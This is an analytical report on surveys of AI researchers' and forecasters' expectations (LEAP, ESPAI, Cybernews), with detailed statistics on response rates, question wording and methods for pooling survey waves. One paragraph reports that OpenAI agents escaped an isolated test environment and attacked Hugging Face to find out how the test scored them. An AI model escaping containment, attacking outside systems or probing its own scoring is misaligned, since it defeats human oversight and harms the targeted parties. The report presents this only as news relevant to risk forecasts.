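| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people gave both sets of answers, so a change in who responded cannot explain the rise. Of the participants, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Two separate samples would have shown this movement only as a small net rise. Among the matched experts, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

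The institute reports 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison, more than five times the 49 from 2019. At most 399 people answered the first wave, so at least 66% were still participating after nine months, compared with 24% in the 2019 follow-up.

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, a fall of at most 18% if no more than 339 answered the first wave, so the two documents probably count completions differently. If experts who found the subject less important dropped out sooner, the 264 could still be a poor guide to how experts in general changed their minds.

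Taking part in the panel may also have changed how its members forecast. They receive background data, see how their forecasts compare with other people's and, as questions resolve, learn how accurate they were. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared information makes forecasts less independent. The gap between experts and superforecasters on the Richter scale shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months. Both groups may have responded to the same news about AI, or the superforecasters may have moved toward the expert view after reading it every month. Asking a fresh sample the same question in spring 2026 would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because its members would have seen the news but not the panel's results.

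### Fresh answers that can be scored

Wave 8 was published about three weeks after its last answers came in, whereas the December 2024 ESPAI wave took 21 months to appear. Even so, the evidence changed while the survey was open. One question was about a benchmark from METR, an organization that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, in human working time. At the start of the survey, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so experts who answered in April had different evidence from those who answered on the last day.

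Questions like this one can be answered within months, unlike ESPAI's main questions. The Forecasting Research Institute pays its accuracy prizes according to proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they actually believe. It can also see quickly when the panel is wrong. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a new model surpassed one of the median expert's forecasts for 2026 soon after that survey closed.

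It is harder to use accuracy in 2026 to judge forecasts about 2050. The institute hopes to find out whether people who do well on near-term questions expect faster or slower progress in the long run. In an earlier forecasting tournament, its researchers found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. The institute will test this again in LEAP with more questions, many of which resolve in 2027 and 2030. Unless a correlation turns up, accurately forecasting next year's benchmark results is no reason to prefer one person's date for AGI over another's.

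### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute's first report, published on 10 November 2025, put the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23% and of "slow" progress at 28%. Panelists had read three long scenarios and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The questionnaire had not asked them for either probability.

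The first criticism came within days, in a forum post by Bouchard (2025), *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. It began with the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI completes about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers. Bouchard argued that such an ambitious lowest option could pull everyone's answers upward. One of the report's authors replied that other people had made the opposite complaint, saying the slow scenario had already happened.

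On 20 November Bouchard added the objection that led to a correction, which was that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Imagine a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect about 85% of the panel to call it rapid, and if it doesn't, about 20% will do so anyway. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances: 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Someone who answers in this way reports 35% while believing 23%.

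The calculation also works backward. If *s* is the predicted share, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise, then the probability of rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability implied by a 23% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
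| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

The published figure is therefore right only if panelists expect their colleagues to be unanimous and correct. But few panelists probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster said he had given his own probability of rapid progress, and titotal suspects that many others did the same. If so, 23% may be close to what they believed. Nobody can tell from the answers which question each person had in mind.

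The institute chose its wording because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but a vote can be counted and used to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that it is useful to ask a stubborn person what their peers will conclude. titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable, but proposed also asking panelists for the plain probability, to separate their views of AI from their views of the panel.

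By 2 December the institute had changed the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the point had no large effect on the report's five main findings, which is fair, since several other questions support each of them. But ETC Journal's copy of Murphy and colleagues' paper still has the original "23% chance".

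Anyone comparing waves needs the wording of the question as well as the number. If the institute repeated the scenario question in 2027 and the average rose from 23% to 35%, the implied probability of rapid progress would rise from 5% to 23% under the assumptions in the table's last row. The higher average could also mean that panelists now expect their colleagues to call progress rapid more readily. If the institute switched to asking for a plain probability, the number could change even if the panelists' views had not.

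The answer format alone can greatly change people's estimates. Bouchard cites an earlier study by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events. The report's author objected that tiny probabilities are especially hard to measure and that this effect is not typical of survey wording in general.

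The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids part of the earlier trouble, because panelists answer with a probability and the milestone is precisely defined. It is still about what a majority of panelists will agree on, and agreement could come years after the system does. The institute's heading, "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", leaves that out. Good Judgment, the company that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, made a similar complaint about the fifth wave, on when AI will match the best human forecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's short summary lost the nuance of the institute's full report.

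### Quick polls in autumn 2026

News outlets can poll researchers faster than either project. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for.

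Among respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. If we count everyone else as expecting it later or never, the median answer is three to five years.

| Survey | Fielded | Milestone | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | October 2023 | Every task, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
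| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Well-trained human level on many intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

The LEAP and Cybernews results differ by about twenty years, though the surveys were only five months apart. The gap is larger than the shift in the HLMI date across all the ESPAI waves from 2016 to 2023. Most of it probably comes from the definitions, since a system can match a well-trained person on many tasks long before it beats the best tenth of professionals in every office job. Cybernews also asked when AGI would arrive, not how likely it was by a given year.

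The sample is too small for fine distinctions. Even if it were random, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Playtech also gives no response rate. Europeans made up 43.7% of respondents and people in Asia 26.2%, which matters because region has affected forecasts in every ESPAI wave examined so far.

The answers on harm can mislead in the same way as LEAP's 23%. Cybernews found that 9.7% of respondents expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity. This is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the 5% in the 2023 ESPAI wave, which is the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

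A month later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the Cybernews poll again. In Playtech's account, 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, 54.9% in total, and the poll also asked about self-improving AI. These similarities don't prove that the polls are the same, but the two articles should count as one piece of evidence until someone confirms that there were two polls. If the articles describe the same poll, "stopping" overstates the position of the 15.7%, who supported only a temporary suspension.

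Portfolio's article of 4 October covers a different survey, the December 2024 ESPAI wave. The article came out while Cybernews was still collecting answers, so that month's news included two "new" surveys of AI researchers whose answers were collected 22 months apart.

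## The December 2024 wave, published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in December 2024, fourteen months after the 2023 wave. The aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2047 to 2042, and the one for full automation of labor (FAOL) from 2116 to 2098. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

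### Who answered

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, it got 2,052 responses (10%), then removed 472 of them (23%) because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio doesn't explain how those people got onto the list. The team has to find an address for each author, so some invitations may have reached other people with the same name as an author.

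The figure of 1,580 makes the 2024 sample look smaller relative to 2023 than it was. The 2023 total of 2,778 counts everyone who entered any answer. The matching figure for 2024 is 2,052, a fall of 26%, whereas comparing 2,778 with 1,580 gives a fall of 43%. By either count, the 2024 wave was smaller than the 2023 wave, so it does not fit the description on AI Impacts' home page, "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time".

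The response rates aren't quite comparable either. The 15% for 2023 leaves out 1,607 addresses that did not work, and including them would lower it to 14%. The 10% for 2024 may include dead addresses, and it also includes the people invited by mistake. If the 472 were the only mistakes, 8% of the intended researchers replied, but the figure would be higher if some of the people who never replied were also invited by mistake.

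The filter could also have moved the forecast. Suppose that 23% of the 2023 respondents were also on the list by mistake and were not removed. For the filter alone to explain the five-year shift in HLMI, they would have had to expect HLMI about 22 years later than everyone else (5 ÷ 0.23), which is twice the 2023 gap between researchers who had studied in Asia and the rest. If many of them were not AI researchers, filtering could instead have made the forecast later, because the non-experts in Walsh's 2017 survey gave much earlier dates than the experts. Running the 2023 answers through the same filter would show whether it moved the forecast.

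The survey team warns that the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less and less at the six venues, which means some of their staff never receive an invitation. Industry researchers who were invited in 2023 were already less likely to respond than others. More reminders or higher payments can help with that, but they can't reach people who weren't invited. If the companies' staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their absence makes the 2042 estimate too late, and the error grows from wave to wave as they publish less.

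### How far the dates moved

Portfolio reports that the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the surveys. The other 19 come from the forecast date moving from 2061 to 2042, and nearly all of that shift happened after the summer of 2022.

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves and 5 years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 waves, though both gaps were about fourteen months. For the first shift, the 95% interval in the fixed-probabilities format reached about five years either side of the estimate. The 2024 sample is much larger than the 2022 one, so if answers varied as much as before and the same share of people forecast HLMI, the margin for the second shift would be nearer four years. The expected wait for HLMI shortened by about six years, because the forecast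 date moved five years earlier and about one year passed. The latest shift is therefore probably more than sampling noise, though its size is uncertain.

### The four waves side by side

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fielded | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Published | May 2017 | August 2022 | January 2024 | September 2026 |
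| Delay | 11 months | Under a month | Under 3 months | 21 months |
| Venues | 2 | 2 (half the authors) | 6 | 6 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 kept) |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% date, HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date, FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | Not in press accounts |
| Median chance of extinction or similar, general question | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
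| The same, from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% | Not in press accounts |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | Not in press accounts |

The table lists 2060 for the 2022 wave because Grace and colleagues calculated that figure in the same analysis as 2047. Portfolio repeats 2059 instead. For the 2016 wave, the table lists the original 2061, while *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058.

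The HLMI and FAOL dates moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. Since then both have moved earlier, and the gap between them shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

### Extinction answers

AI Impacts asks about the worst outcomes in two ways. One question, from 2016, lists five possible outcomes of HLMI, the worst of them "extremely bad". Since 2022 respondents have also estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". Each respondent gets one of three versions at random. The general version has no time limit, another covers only harm from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third, added in 2023, covers the next 100 years.

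Answers about extinction risk barely changed until 2023. All three medians that AI Impacts could compare stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. By 2023, an old figure for extinction risk was therefore much less out of date than an old date for HLMI.

In 2024 the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can rise much more than the mean because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 52 of 100 people say 5% or less and 48 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If three people move from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10% and the mean rises by 0.15 percentage points. The real shift was larger than in this example, but "twice as worried" is still a poor description of it.

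The 10% median is also less secure than the older 5% median. In its FAQ, AI Impacts tested the 2023 median by assuming that the people who had dropped out were the least concerned of all, and the median stayed at 5%. The 2024 median would not pass the same test. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 of the 1,580 researchers answered. About 760 of them (51%) gave a probability of at least 10%, and about 730 gave less. If roughly two thirds of the 91 missing researchers would also have given less than 10%, the median would fall below 10%. It is safer to say that half the researchers put the risk at about 10% or more.

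SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* attributes the median of 10% and a mean of 18% to 1,489 answers. Portfolio's account shows that 1,489 is the total for all three versions, so fewer people answered the general one.

It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. Some mentioned disasters other than extinction in their comments, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can give a catastrophe that probability and still name misinformation as their main concern. In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial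 or extreme concern, compared with 43% to 46% for the scenarios closest to a loss of control.

### Twenty-one months

Every earlier wave had come out in less than a year. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked forum users for surveys of AI researchers from 2024 or 2025, because the known ones were a few years old. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. On 31 October 2025 AI Impacts posted its FAQ, which still described them as "coming soon". In the FAQ, Grace explained that the 2022 results had appeared without journal review because publication is slow and "AI survey results are much more interesting sooner than later". The 2024 results came out almost eleven months after the FAQ.

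Publishing in a journal does not obviously explain the delay. The 2023 wave's paper also went through a journal and appeared there only in 2025, but AI Impacts had posted a preprint within three months of the last answers. A short preprint of the 2024 figures in early 2025 would have made 2042 the newest public date. Instead, anyone who correctly quoted the latest published ESPAI result in 2025 or the first eight months of 2026 gave a date five years later than the one in researchers' most recent answers.

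Old figures also remain in use after new ones are published. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared 241 language models' answers to the general extinction question with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 wave. The models' median was 10%, twice the researchers' median in 2023 but the same as their median in 2024.

### Events between the answers and the results

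The data were more than 18 months old when they came out, which makes the answers to the timing questions less significant. Portfolio notes the data's age but says it does not reduce their significance.

The question on automating AI researchers has probably aged most. In 2016 respondents put that job decades behind truck driving. By September 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), staff at leading AI companies were handing core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some had stopped writing code themselves. The paper argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it happens on computers and has clear measures of success. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a test by Anthropic staff in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than humans 64% of the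 time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Some of this evidence is weak. The same paper says Anthropic researchers' estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve. But respondents in December 2024 had seen none of this evidence, and it could also affect FAOL forecasts because the FAOL group considers this occupation before giving its final date.

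Progress in mathematics and science is relevant to the narrower milestones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, which concluded in 2026 that the best models match or exceed people on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions AI systems answering mathematical problems that had been open for decades, a task the 2023 wave added. These results are weaker evidence about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, including physical ones.

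In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them. The attack is most relevant to the version of the extinction question about human inability to control AI. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. That is a much stronger claim than the survey's 10%, which has no time limit and includes outcomes short of extinction.

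On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. ESPAI asks researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, while support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Respondents were comparing against the pace of 2024, so anyone who gave the same answer today would be asking for a different pace.

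None of this shows what the researchers would answer now. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writes that it has become very hard to name a concrete task that colleagues are sure AI will not manage soon. That is one person's impression, though it concerns the kind of people ESPAI surveys. LEAP's experts raised their rating of AI's effect on society within those 21 months, which is firmer evidence, but nobody can convert that rise into years to subtract from 2042.

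## Combining the four waves: a worked example

To get a single date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the four ESPAI waves, one can use the latest, 2042, or average all four in the hope that more answers give a better estimate. The choice of weights changes the result by about ten years. None of the common choices corrects for the age of the newest answers, which date from December 2024 and will be two years old by December 2026.

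### Four sets of weights

Every weighted average of the waves has the form

D = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄),

where d is a wave's 50% date and w is its weight. Weights that depend on age also need a single fielding date for each wave. The midpoints of the fieldwork are 31 May 2016, 8 July 2022 and 17 October 2023. Press accounts give only the month for the last wave, so the calculation assumes 15 December 2024. The midpoints of the second and third waves are fifteen months apart. AI Impacts puts the gap at fourteen, which is right if one counts from the end of the 2022 fieldwork to the start of the next.

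The calculation uses the numbers of respondents that AI Impacts lists: 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580. The table shows each wave's share of the total weight.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 | |
| Latest wave only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2042 |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2052.5 |
| Weights by respondents | 6.5% | 13.5% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 2048.2 |
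| Respondents, halving each year | 0.03% | 4.6% | 42.0% | 53.4% | 2044.9 |

Measured in years after 2042, the average weighted by respondents is (352 × 19 + 738 × 18 + 2,778 × 5 + 1,580 × 0) ÷ 5,448, or 6.2 years. In the last row, an answer's weight halves for every year between it and December 2024, so the 738 respondents from 2022 count as 136, and the 352 from 2016 count as one.

Weighting the four waves equally gives a date that falls between their estimates but matches none of them. Weighting by number of respondents gives the 2023 wave half the weight only because AI Impacts reached more people that year. A larger sample reduces random error but does not make the answers more recent.

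Small differences in the inputs barely change the result. Counting all 2,052 people who responded in 2024, before AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, moves it from 2048.2 to 2047.7. Using only people who forecast HLMI would also change little, because they made up about 62% of respondents in both waves for which the number is public. The half-life matters more. The pooled date is 2043.5 with a half-life of six months, 2046 with two years and 2047 with five years.

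An analyst could choose the half-life that would have best predicted each next wave, but with these four waves that method always selects the shortest one. Each wave's date was earlier than the one before, so any weight on older waves would have moved the pooled date further from the next result.

The choice of question still matters more than the choice of weights. The same four rules give 2098, 2129, 2119 and 2109 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The earliest of these is 45 years later than the latest pooled date for HLMI.

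### Why the pooled date never ages

Halving the weights every year looks like a way to account for old answers, but it accounts only for differences in age between waves. The weight of wave i at time T is

wᵢ = nᵢ × 2^(−(T − tᵢ)/h),

where nᵢ is the number of respondents, tᵢ is the fielding date and h is the half-life. This equals 2^(−T/h) × nᵢ × 2^(tᵢ/h). The factor 2^(−T/h) is the same for every wave, so it cancels when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. The pooled date therefore depends on the gaps between waves but not on when somebody does the calculation.

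| Calculation date | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total weight | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.9 | 136 | 1,242 | 1,580 | 2,959 | 2044.9 |
| December 2026 | 0.2 | 34 | 311 | 395 | 740 | 2044.9 |
| December 2036 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2044.9 |

In December 2036, all 5,448 people together would carry less weight than one new respondent, yet the pooled date would still be 2045. Readers can't tell from the pooled date that the data have aged unless the analyst also reports the total weight.

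Only exponential decay behaves this way, and other curves cause a different problem. If an answer's weight is 1/(1 + its age in years), the pooled date is 2045.5 in December 2024 and 2046.7 in December 2026. The date moves more than a year later without any new answers, because the waves' weights become more nearly equal as they age and the older waves regain influence.

### How analysts pool election polls

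Election analysts also combine surveys from different dates, and their standard method accounts for the passage of time. Simon Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005) applies it to 66 polls by five organizations before the 2004 Australian election to track daily support for the governing Coalition.

He starts with polls taken at about the same time. Suppose one poll of 1,400 people puts the Coalition at 53% and another of 2,500 people puts it at 50%. Weighting each poll by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error, gives 51.1%. The margin of error falls to 1.5 percentage points, from 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls. Weighting ESPAI waves by respondents is roughly the same calculation, but it is valid only if all the surveys measure the same quantity, and opinion in 2016 is a different quantity from opinion in 2024.

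Jackman's model therefore includes an opinion that nobody sees directly and that can change from day to day:

yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σᵢ²)

μᵢ = α(tᵢ) + δ(jᵢ)

α(t) ~ N(α(t − 1), ω²)

Here "~ N(m, v)" means "comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v".

| Symbol | In Jackman's election | For the ESPAI waves |
|---|---|---|
| yᵢ | Coalition share in poll i | Published 50% date from wave i |
| α(t) | True Coalition support on day t | Average forecast of the whole field at time t |
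| δ(j) | Bias of polling organization j | Effect of a wave's sampling, wording and analysis |
| σᵢ | Sampling error of poll i | Sampling error of wave i |
| μᵢ | What poll i would show without sampling error | What wave i would show without sampling error |
| ω | Typical change in support in one day | Typical change in the field's date in one year |

Pollsters call δ a house effect, meaning a lasting difference between surveys caused by one survey's own methods. For now, we assume that all house effects are zero.

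The three changes between the ESPAI waves give a rough value for ω. In a random drift of this kind, the expected squared change grows in proportion to time, so dividing each squared change by the years it took gives comparable values of 1² ÷ 6.1 = 0.2, 13² ÷ 1.28 = 132 and 5² ÷ 1.16 = 22. Their average is 51, so ω is about √51, or 7 years. This estimate is shaky because 86% of the total comes from the jump between 2022 and 2023.

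When a new wave arrives, the estimate moves toward it by the fraction

K = P / (P + σ²),

where P is the variance of the estimate just before the wave. A sampling error of about 1.2 years for the 2023 wave and 1.5 for the 2024 wave would fit the margins in the earlier comparisons. Then P is about 59 by December 2024, K is 0.96, and the pooled date is 2042.2. The drift between ESPAI waves is so large relative to the sampling error that the older waves contribute almost nothing, and the model comes close to quoting the latest one. During an election campaign the opposite holds. Polls appear every few days, opinion moves little between them, and pooling helps a great deal. In the second-to-last week, Jackman's estimates were about as precise as daily polls of 3,000 people.

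The model also handles silence. If no wave arrives, the center of the estimate stays where it is, and its variance grows:

V(T) = V(last wave) + ω² × (T − t of the last wave).

| Date | 95% range if the 50% date drifts | 95% range if the logarithm of the wait drifts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2039–2045 | 2039–2045 |
| December 2025 | 2028–2056 | 2035–2053 |
| December 2026 | 2022–2062 | 2034–2058 |

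The middle column includes dates that have already passed, which is impossible for a milestone not yet reached. The right-hand column avoids this by letting the logarithm of the remaining wait drift, so the date can approach the present but never precede it. The typical yearly change in the wait, estimated from the same three steps, is about a quarter in either direction.

These ranges are for the average answer researchers would give if AI Impacts asked them again, not for when HLMI will arrive, which is far more uncertain. They also rest on the assumption that the drift between waves has no preferred direction, although all three changes went the same way.

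### Drift and house effects look the same

The example sets the house effects to zero for convenience, but in the 2004 campaign they were large. Jackman estimates that an online poll with self-selected participants understated the Coalition's share by 5.7 points on average, and another company's mostly face-to-face polls by 4.9. Differences between organizations made up 41% of the variation in the polls.

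He could estimate these errors because the election revealed the true figure, 52.74%. Without it, he writes, the model "unravels", because no calculation can find both the true level of support and each pollster's bias. As substitutes, he discusses reusing each pollster's errors from past elections or assuming that the errors cancel out on average. He had made the second assumption before the election, but the result showed that the five organizations had underestimated the Coalition by an average of 2.8 points. Pooling polls that err in the same direction increases confidence in a biased estimate.

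ESPAI has four published dates and no equivalent of an election result to check them against. If each wave has its own house effect, there are eight unknowns, a house effect and a true expert view for each wave, and only four dates to estimate them from. Very different histories of expert opinion therefore fit the dates perfectly.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
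| History A: opinion | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| History A: house effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History B: opinion | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 |
| History B: house effect | +1 | 0 | −13 | −18 |
| History C: opinion | 2061 | 2060 | 2054 | 2049 |
| History C: house effect | 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 |

In history A, researchers' opinion changed by 19 years, in history B it never changed, and in history C the larger 2023 survey introduced a permanent shift of seven years. In each history, adding opinion and house effect gives the published dates, so we cannot use those dates alone to choose between the histories.

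The problem is smaller if the house effect is the same in all four waves, because it then cancels when an analyst subtracts one wave from another. The measured changes are then accurate, even though the level may be wrong. AI Impacts relies on this when it argues that nearly identical questions let it report changes accurately. The effect could be constant if, for example, one group of researchers were always underrepresented to the same degree. But the venues, the question order and the screening of respondents changed between waves.

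A polling organization can also change its methods partway through a series. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) models such a change at the pollster Reid Research with an extra term:

μᵢ = α(tᵢ) + δ(jᵢ) + γxᵢ,

where xᵢ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and γ is the size of the jump. For one party, New Zealand First, the effect barely moved, and Reid Research continued to understate its vote by about 1.5 points. Other pollsters' results make it possible to estimate γ, since a real swing would show up in their polls too. No other survey ran in parallel with ESPAI using the same question. From 2022 to 2023, the data fix only the sum of the change in opinion and γ, which is −13 years.

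The Harvard event survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case of the same difficulty, with a gap of roughly 45 points between its audience and the researchers of 2023. By the December 2024 ESPAI wave, researchers' median had risen from 5% to 10%, which accounts for 5 of the 45 points. Unless researchers' estimates rose sharply after 2024, most of the gap must come from differences in the audience and the question.

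An election shows how people vote, which is what pollsters try to measure. The arrival of HLMI would show whether the researchers' forecasts had been accurate, but not what the field as a whole believed in 2023, so it could not replace an election result. The nearest equivalent to an election would be a survey that almost every researcher answered.

### Bridges between waves

Survey designers can separate a change in opinion from a change in method by building a bridge, meaning a part of one wave that uses the methods of the previous one. If a new wave changes the definition of HLMI, the organizers can randomly give half of the respondents the old wording. Both halves answer at the same time, so opinion is the same in each, and the difference between their dates estimates the effect of the wording:

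γ ≈ (date with the new wording) − (date with the old wording).

The analyst then compares the half of the sample that got the old wording with the previous wave to measure the change in opinion. The 2019 survey did not allow this comparison, because nobody in its new sample got the old definition.

AI Impacts already assigns question versions at random, so an old-wording group would mean only one more branch. With the 1.5-year sampling error assumed above for the latest wave, a wave of the same size, split in half, would measure the effect only to within about six years either way. That is barely enough to detect a seven-year shift, as in history C, and not enough to detect a two-year shift. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin would take four times as many people, or about 3,900 HLMI forecasts, compared with 1,714 in the largest wave so far.

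When a survey changes whom it asks, sampling both the old and new groups in the same wave makes it possible to estimate the effect of the change. The 2023 wave did this for publication venues. Grace and colleagues found a gap of three months between the forecasts of authors from the old and new venues, so the new venues can explain almost none of the seven-year house effect in history C. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of question order, because AI Impacts changed the order for all respondents at once.

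Returning respondents would provide a stronger bridge between waves. Suppose AI Impacts had invited all 2,778 respondents from 2023 again in 2024 and they had answered at the overall rate of 10%. About 280 people would have answered twice, though only some of them would have forecast HLMI both times. Changes in their answers could not come from a change in who responded. Comparing them with new respondents in the same wave would also show whether the two groups differ, either because some kinds of people are more likely to return or because answering once affects later answers. Telling these causes apart would require the returning group's earlier answers.

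### Extending the last step

An analyst could continue the trend instead of averaging old dates. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the date moved five years earlier in about fourteen months, or 4.3 years per year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 2033 by December 2026. The 2033 date is a guess about what researchers would answer then, although a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of when HLMI will arrive.

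The method can be tested on two past waves. As of July 2022, extrapolating the previous step gave 2060 for the next wave. The result was 2047, so the method missed by 13 years, as did assuming no change. As of October 2023, extrapolating the step from 2060 to 2047 gave 2035 for December 2024. The result was 2042, so the method missed by seven years, while assuming no change missed by five. The method did not beat assuming no change in either test, though two tests are little evidence.

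Random error alone makes the 2033 figure unreliable. A one-year error in the 2024 date shifts the extrapolated date by 2.7 years, because it affects both the starting point and the slope. With the sampling errors assumed above, the 95% range runs from about 2024 to 2042.

The result also depends on which trend the analyst extends. Between the last two waves, the wait for HLMI fell by a quarter, from 24 years to 18. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, it will be 11 years in December 2026, which puts HLMI in 2037 instead of 2033. Extending the average speed since 2016 gives 2038, and extending the speed since 2022 gives 2027. The analyst cannot tell from the four dates which of these is right.

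Extending the straight line also gives an odd result. The forecast date gets earlier by 4.3 years a year while the calendar advances by one, so the two would meet in the spring of 2028, when researchers would have to say that HLMI has an even chance of already existing. Anyone who expects to revise a forecast in a known direction should revise it now, so researchers who were confident of this path would already forecast that date. Groups are not always so consistent, and surveys can show long trends because opinion adjusts slowly or because new people join the field. But given this argument, the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts that the trend will continue.

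### Pooling curves instead of dates

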